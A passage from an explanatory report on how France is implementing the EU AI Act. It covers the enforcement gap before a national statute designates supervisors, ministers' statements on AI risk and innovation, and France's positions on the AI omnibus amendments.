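These figures are maximums. In setting a fine, an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted deliberately and whether it cooperated. The Act lets each state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and whether courts or regulators impose the fines. The rule on fining public bodies matters a great deal in France because the CNIL would supervise police and border systems. A ban on state use of a system is weaker if the supervisor can order a ministry to stop using it but cannot fine the ministry.

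### What France can enforce in December 2026

The Act's first provisions, including its bans on certain AI practices, took effect on 2 February 2025. Others, including transparency rules for AI-generated content, followed on 2 August 2026. A person or competitor can rely on these provisions in a French court without waiting for the statute, but no French regulator can yet order a company to withdraw a system under the Act or impose a fine under Article 99.

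The CNIL already has one limited role. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) states that France officially designated it in 2025 as an authority protecting fundamental rights, with an alert and inspection function for high-risk systems. The CNIL expected to receive further powers in 2026, but that now looks very unlikely because both bills were still unfinished in December.

French regulators can also use the laws they already enforce. In the call-centre case, an employee could complain to the CNIL about the recording and analysis of their voice. The CNIL could investigate under the GDPR, order the employer to stop and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the €2 billion group, the maximum would be €80 million, compared with €140 million under the AI Act. But the CNIL would have to prove a breach of data protection law and could not rely on the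 AI Act's ban alone.

The DGCCRF could likewise act against a chatbot that used misleading sales practices, or a dangerous toy containing AI. The gap is wider where the AI Act creates a new duty, such as marking AI-generated images in a machine-readable way. A company that ignores that duty faces little risk from a French regulator for now.

The delay protects developers of general-purpose models less, because the EU's powers over them do not depend on a French statute. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and fine them up to 3% of annual turnover, according to *L'UE a mis en œuvre de nouveaux pouvoirs*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The amended Act also contains new articles on the AI Office's own supervisory powers, including fines and periodic penalty payments (Articles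 75a to 75d, listed in *CHAPITRE IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

It is less certain whether a French authority could later fine a company for what it did during the gap. The company could argue that no French rule allowed the penalty at the time, and French constitutional law forbids retroactive punishment, including by regulators. The authority could reply that the prohibition and the maximum fine were already in a regulation that applied directly. A company that kept using a banned system after the French law took effect would have a much weaker defence.

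## What have the responsible ministers said about AI risk and innovation?

Three people held France's digital portfolio while the government was deciding who should supervise the AI Act. Clara Chappaz, a former head of the state's start-up programme La French Tech, held it from September 2024 until 5 October 2025. From December 2024 she was a junior minister under Éric Lombard, the economy minister. Naïma Moutchou then held it for a week, in a government that resigned the morning after it took office. Anne Le Hénanff, until then a member of the National Assembly, took over on 12 October 2025, with Roland Lescure as economy minister. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), she still held the post on 20 May 2026, when she testified before a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence.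 She also held it on 4 November.

Chappaz and Le Hénanff spoke about AI mostly in terms of economic strength and national independence. They also named risks, but in their known statements neither explained why the ministry chose the supervisors it did.

### Chappaz after the Paris summit

On 18 March 2025 Chappaz told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the AI summit France had hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February was an immense success (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). About sixty countries had signed its declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, although the United States and the United Kingdom had refused. She also pointed to a new foundation, Current AI, which had an initial €400 million for AI projects and open models, and to a coalition on AI's environmental footprint.

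She promised to make sure that the AI Act applied in France in a balanced way that favoured innovation. She said the Act helped ensure fair competition and regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She warned that it must not hold back innovation in practice, and said Europe had to build AI, not just consume or regulate it.

That account of the Act is only partly right, because the high-risk categories depend on use, but the Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, told Chappaz that the EU had weakened its requirements partly under pressure from American technology companies and from Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer. She replied that France had always argued for regulating AI according to its use, but did not address the companies' influence.

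The dangers she described in her opening statement were mainly cyberattacks, foreign interference and dependence on foreign technology. When a Socialist deputy asked about elections, she agreed that AI lets people produce misleading content on a new scale, and recalled the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president told his country to lay down its arms. She added that hostile actors do not always need AI to interfere, and that AI can also help detect the content they produce.

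Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked what resources INESIA, the new AI evaluation institute, would have, and whether it would be too small to matter. Chappaz said the government had preferred to pool existing institutes, such as the computer science institute Inria, because an extra body would have cost more. INESIA would assess AI models' security, transparency and compliance with the Act, and would help those who check products on the market. She gave no budget or staff numbers in her reply. INESIA can test a system for a regulator, but it cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw the system, so France still needed supervisors.

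### Le Hénanff in January and November 2026

Le Hénanff first spoke to the Assembly's economic affairs committee as minister on 13 January 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2026). She described digital technology and AI as "régalien", a French term for the core functions of the state, such as defence and justice. She saw immense potential in them, but also risks to France's values, to democracy and to the most vulnerable people, especially children. She listed cyberattacks, data capture, economic espionage and the manipulation of information as threats.

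Le Hénanff said French technology companies needed clear, stable rules and orders from public and private customers to grow. She thought companies that failed to adopt AI might disappear. By 2030, she wanted half of very small businesses, 80% of small and mid-sized ones and all large groups to be using it. The main tool for this is the DGE's "Osez l'IA" plan. She also said that she and another minister, David Amiel, had begun introducing Mistral's products in the ministries, which makes the state a customer of the company as well as a supporter.

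On protection, she said that public trust depended on enforcing existing rules, particularly European ones, and that stronger powers to investigate and punish were needed because of generative AI. But no regulator in France could yet punish anyone under the AI Act. She did not mention this, and no deputy asked about it. When the designations came back before the Senate five weeks later, Martin, the junior minister for industry, presented them.

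The sharpest exchange about harm concerned Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Louise Morel, a centrist deputy, said users were asking it to undress women in photographs. Le Hénanff called this unacceptable and told the committee, "There is no impunity." She said the government had gone to court to demand the removal of illegal content and penalties for those responsible, and cited the criminal penalty for sexual deepfakes of up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

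That offence mainly concerns people who share such images and is harder to apply to the company that supplies the tool. In Brussels, the French government did more than the minister's answer had suggested. It argued that existing law was not enough to hold AI providers responsible, and proposed adding such tools to the Act's list of banned practices, according to Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *L'omnibus numérique européen*.

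Chappaz and Le Hénanff both treated AI risk largely as misuse, foreign pressure and insecure infrastructure. In her opening statement, Chappaz did not mention the possibility that developers could lose control of very advanced systems, nor did Le Hénanff in hers ten months later.

On 4 November 2026, three weeks before the new bill reached the Council of Ministers, Le Hénanff appeared before the Senate's economic affairs committee. She defended a sustainable, inclusive and sovereign French "third way" that would avoid dependence on Chinese or American models, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi*. She wanted public buyers to favour European suppliers, and answered senators' concerns about data centres, regional inequality and cyberattacks. The broadcaster's short summary includes nothing about the AI Act or its supervisors.

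### Did the ministers' words shape the choice?

Chappaz promised to favour innovation nearly six months before the September 2025 plan. The plan fits that promise in giving a coordinating role to the ministry's industrial policy department, but it also gives a leading role to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Germany's government used innovation as an argument for leaving data protection authorities out. The promise is compatible with almost any division of the work, so it does little to explain why the ministry chose this one.

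Chappaz's answer about INESIA is a better clue because she gave a reason, which was that pooling existing bodies avoids the cost of a new one. The September plan also uses existing bodies for supervision. But de Mercey and Ravier had already described the habit of giving new digital powers to existing bodies in a 2023 

account, before she took office, so she may have been repeating the ministry's usual approach.

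The political calendar also does little to show who steered the choice. The designations were already in the draft bill by 4 September 2025, so the main choices date from when Lombard and Chappaz were fully in office. Prime Minister François Bayrou lost a confidence vote on 8 September, and the DGE published its chart the next day, under the outgoing government. The designations were removed from the bill sometime before 10 November, by which time Moutchou and Le Hénanff had each held the digital portfolio. Any of these ministers, or the prime minister's office, could have approved the removal. The speeches cannot settle the question, but a written instruction to the DGE or the minutes of an interministerial meeting could.

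### What France asked for in the AI omnibus

Ministers had more visible influence in Brussels, where France negotiated the Act itself. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would postpone the duties for high-risk systems and change several other parts of the Act. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. Asked in January about the wider digital package and its effect on the GDPR, Le Hénanff said it would simplify the rules on AI and data protection and so help European companies compete with the American giants.

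Ten days after that hearing, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that France was seeking allies to split the proposal in two. The EU would deal with the urgent delay separately, leaving room for more far-reaching changes to the Act. Other countries doubted that this was the best way forward. This is a single press report, and it is unclear which changes France had in mind.

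Splitting the delay from the other changes can be consistent with Le Hénanff's call for stable rules, because a quick delay would have told companies where they stood before August 2026. But a second, deeper round of amendments would have left them uncertain about the rest of the Act for longer. The European Parliament instead adopted the delay and the other changes together on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

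On several specific points France asked for more protection, and it got much of what it wanted:

| Issue | France's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New dates for high-risk duties | Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Marking AI-generated content | No delay | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Ban | Ban |
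| Systems that make child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban |
| Giving product safety laws priority over the Act | More analysis first | Priority for machinery rules only |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start when the standards were ready, and no later than the two dates in the table. France preferred certainty, and the other governments and the Parliament agreed. This delays the duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and policing, by sixteen months. Morin-Desailly and Daniel wrote in May that the ban on child abuse material had failed in the negotiations, and the Senate repeated this on 19 June, but the text that the European Parliament adopted on 16 June contains the ban.

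The delay made France's missing statute less urgent, because no authority has to check compliance with the high-risk duties before December 2027. France still needs the statute, though, because each state's authorities must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and France has to decide which of its authorities will run it.

### The case against reopening the Act

Morin-Desailly, who also sits on the CNIL, and the Socialist senator Karine Daniel examined the omnibus for the Senate's European affairs committee. They accepted the delay because companies still lacked the standards and guidance they needed, and they supported France's demand for fixed dates. They objected to how much else the Commission had added without an impact assessment and with little time for consultation.

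They saw this as a form of "regulatory capture", arguing that AI changes so quickly, and companies know so much more about it than officials, that the rules can end up following the industry's wishes. They show that the conditions for capture exist, but not that a particular company obtained a particular clause. The late standards are enough to explain the delay.

France Digitale, an association of 2,000 start-ups and other digital companies, told Morin-Desailly and Daniel on 29 April 2026 that its members welcomed the simpler paperwork for smaller firms. It said they had not particularly expected new measures on AI apart from the delay, and had already started working to comply with the Act. If so, the deeper reform that France reportedly sought in January was not an obvious priority for its start-ups.

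The senators also answered the argument about competitiveness by noting that the amended rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies, so a lighter rule helps those companies too. The exception is relief reserved for smaller businesses, which they supported.

*Repenser le Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, makes a broader case for leaving the Act alone. It recommends that the EU enforce its existing digital rules before reopening them, avoid slowing the regulation of high-risk AI, and set realistic timetables from the start so that it does not have to postpone deadlines later. The advice on timetables is sensible for the next law but came too late for this one, because companies would have faced the high-risk duties in August 2026 without the standards. The advice to enforce first is harder for the French government to dismiss, because the government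 was discussing changes to the Act in Brussels before it had given anyone in France the power to enforce it.

The closest thing to a government reply is Le Hénanff's January remark about competing with American giants. She made it four months before the senators published their report, and it does not address their point that those giants also benefit.

The omnibus also moved some future work from national authorities to the Commission. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, with exceptions such as sectors that have their own supervisor. The CNIL warned the senators that national authorities might then be unable to open a case even if the AI Office had decided against opening one. The Sénat's *Résolution européenne* (2026) takes up the senators' alternative, under which a national authority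 could act until the AI Office decided to take over.

Under the new rule, if Mistral built a manipulative chatbot on its own model, the case would normally go to Brussels. This reduces the risk that, under the September 2025 plan, the DGE would coordinate supervision of a company it also promotes. A start-up that built a similar chatbot on another company's model would still answer to the DGCCRF and Arcom.
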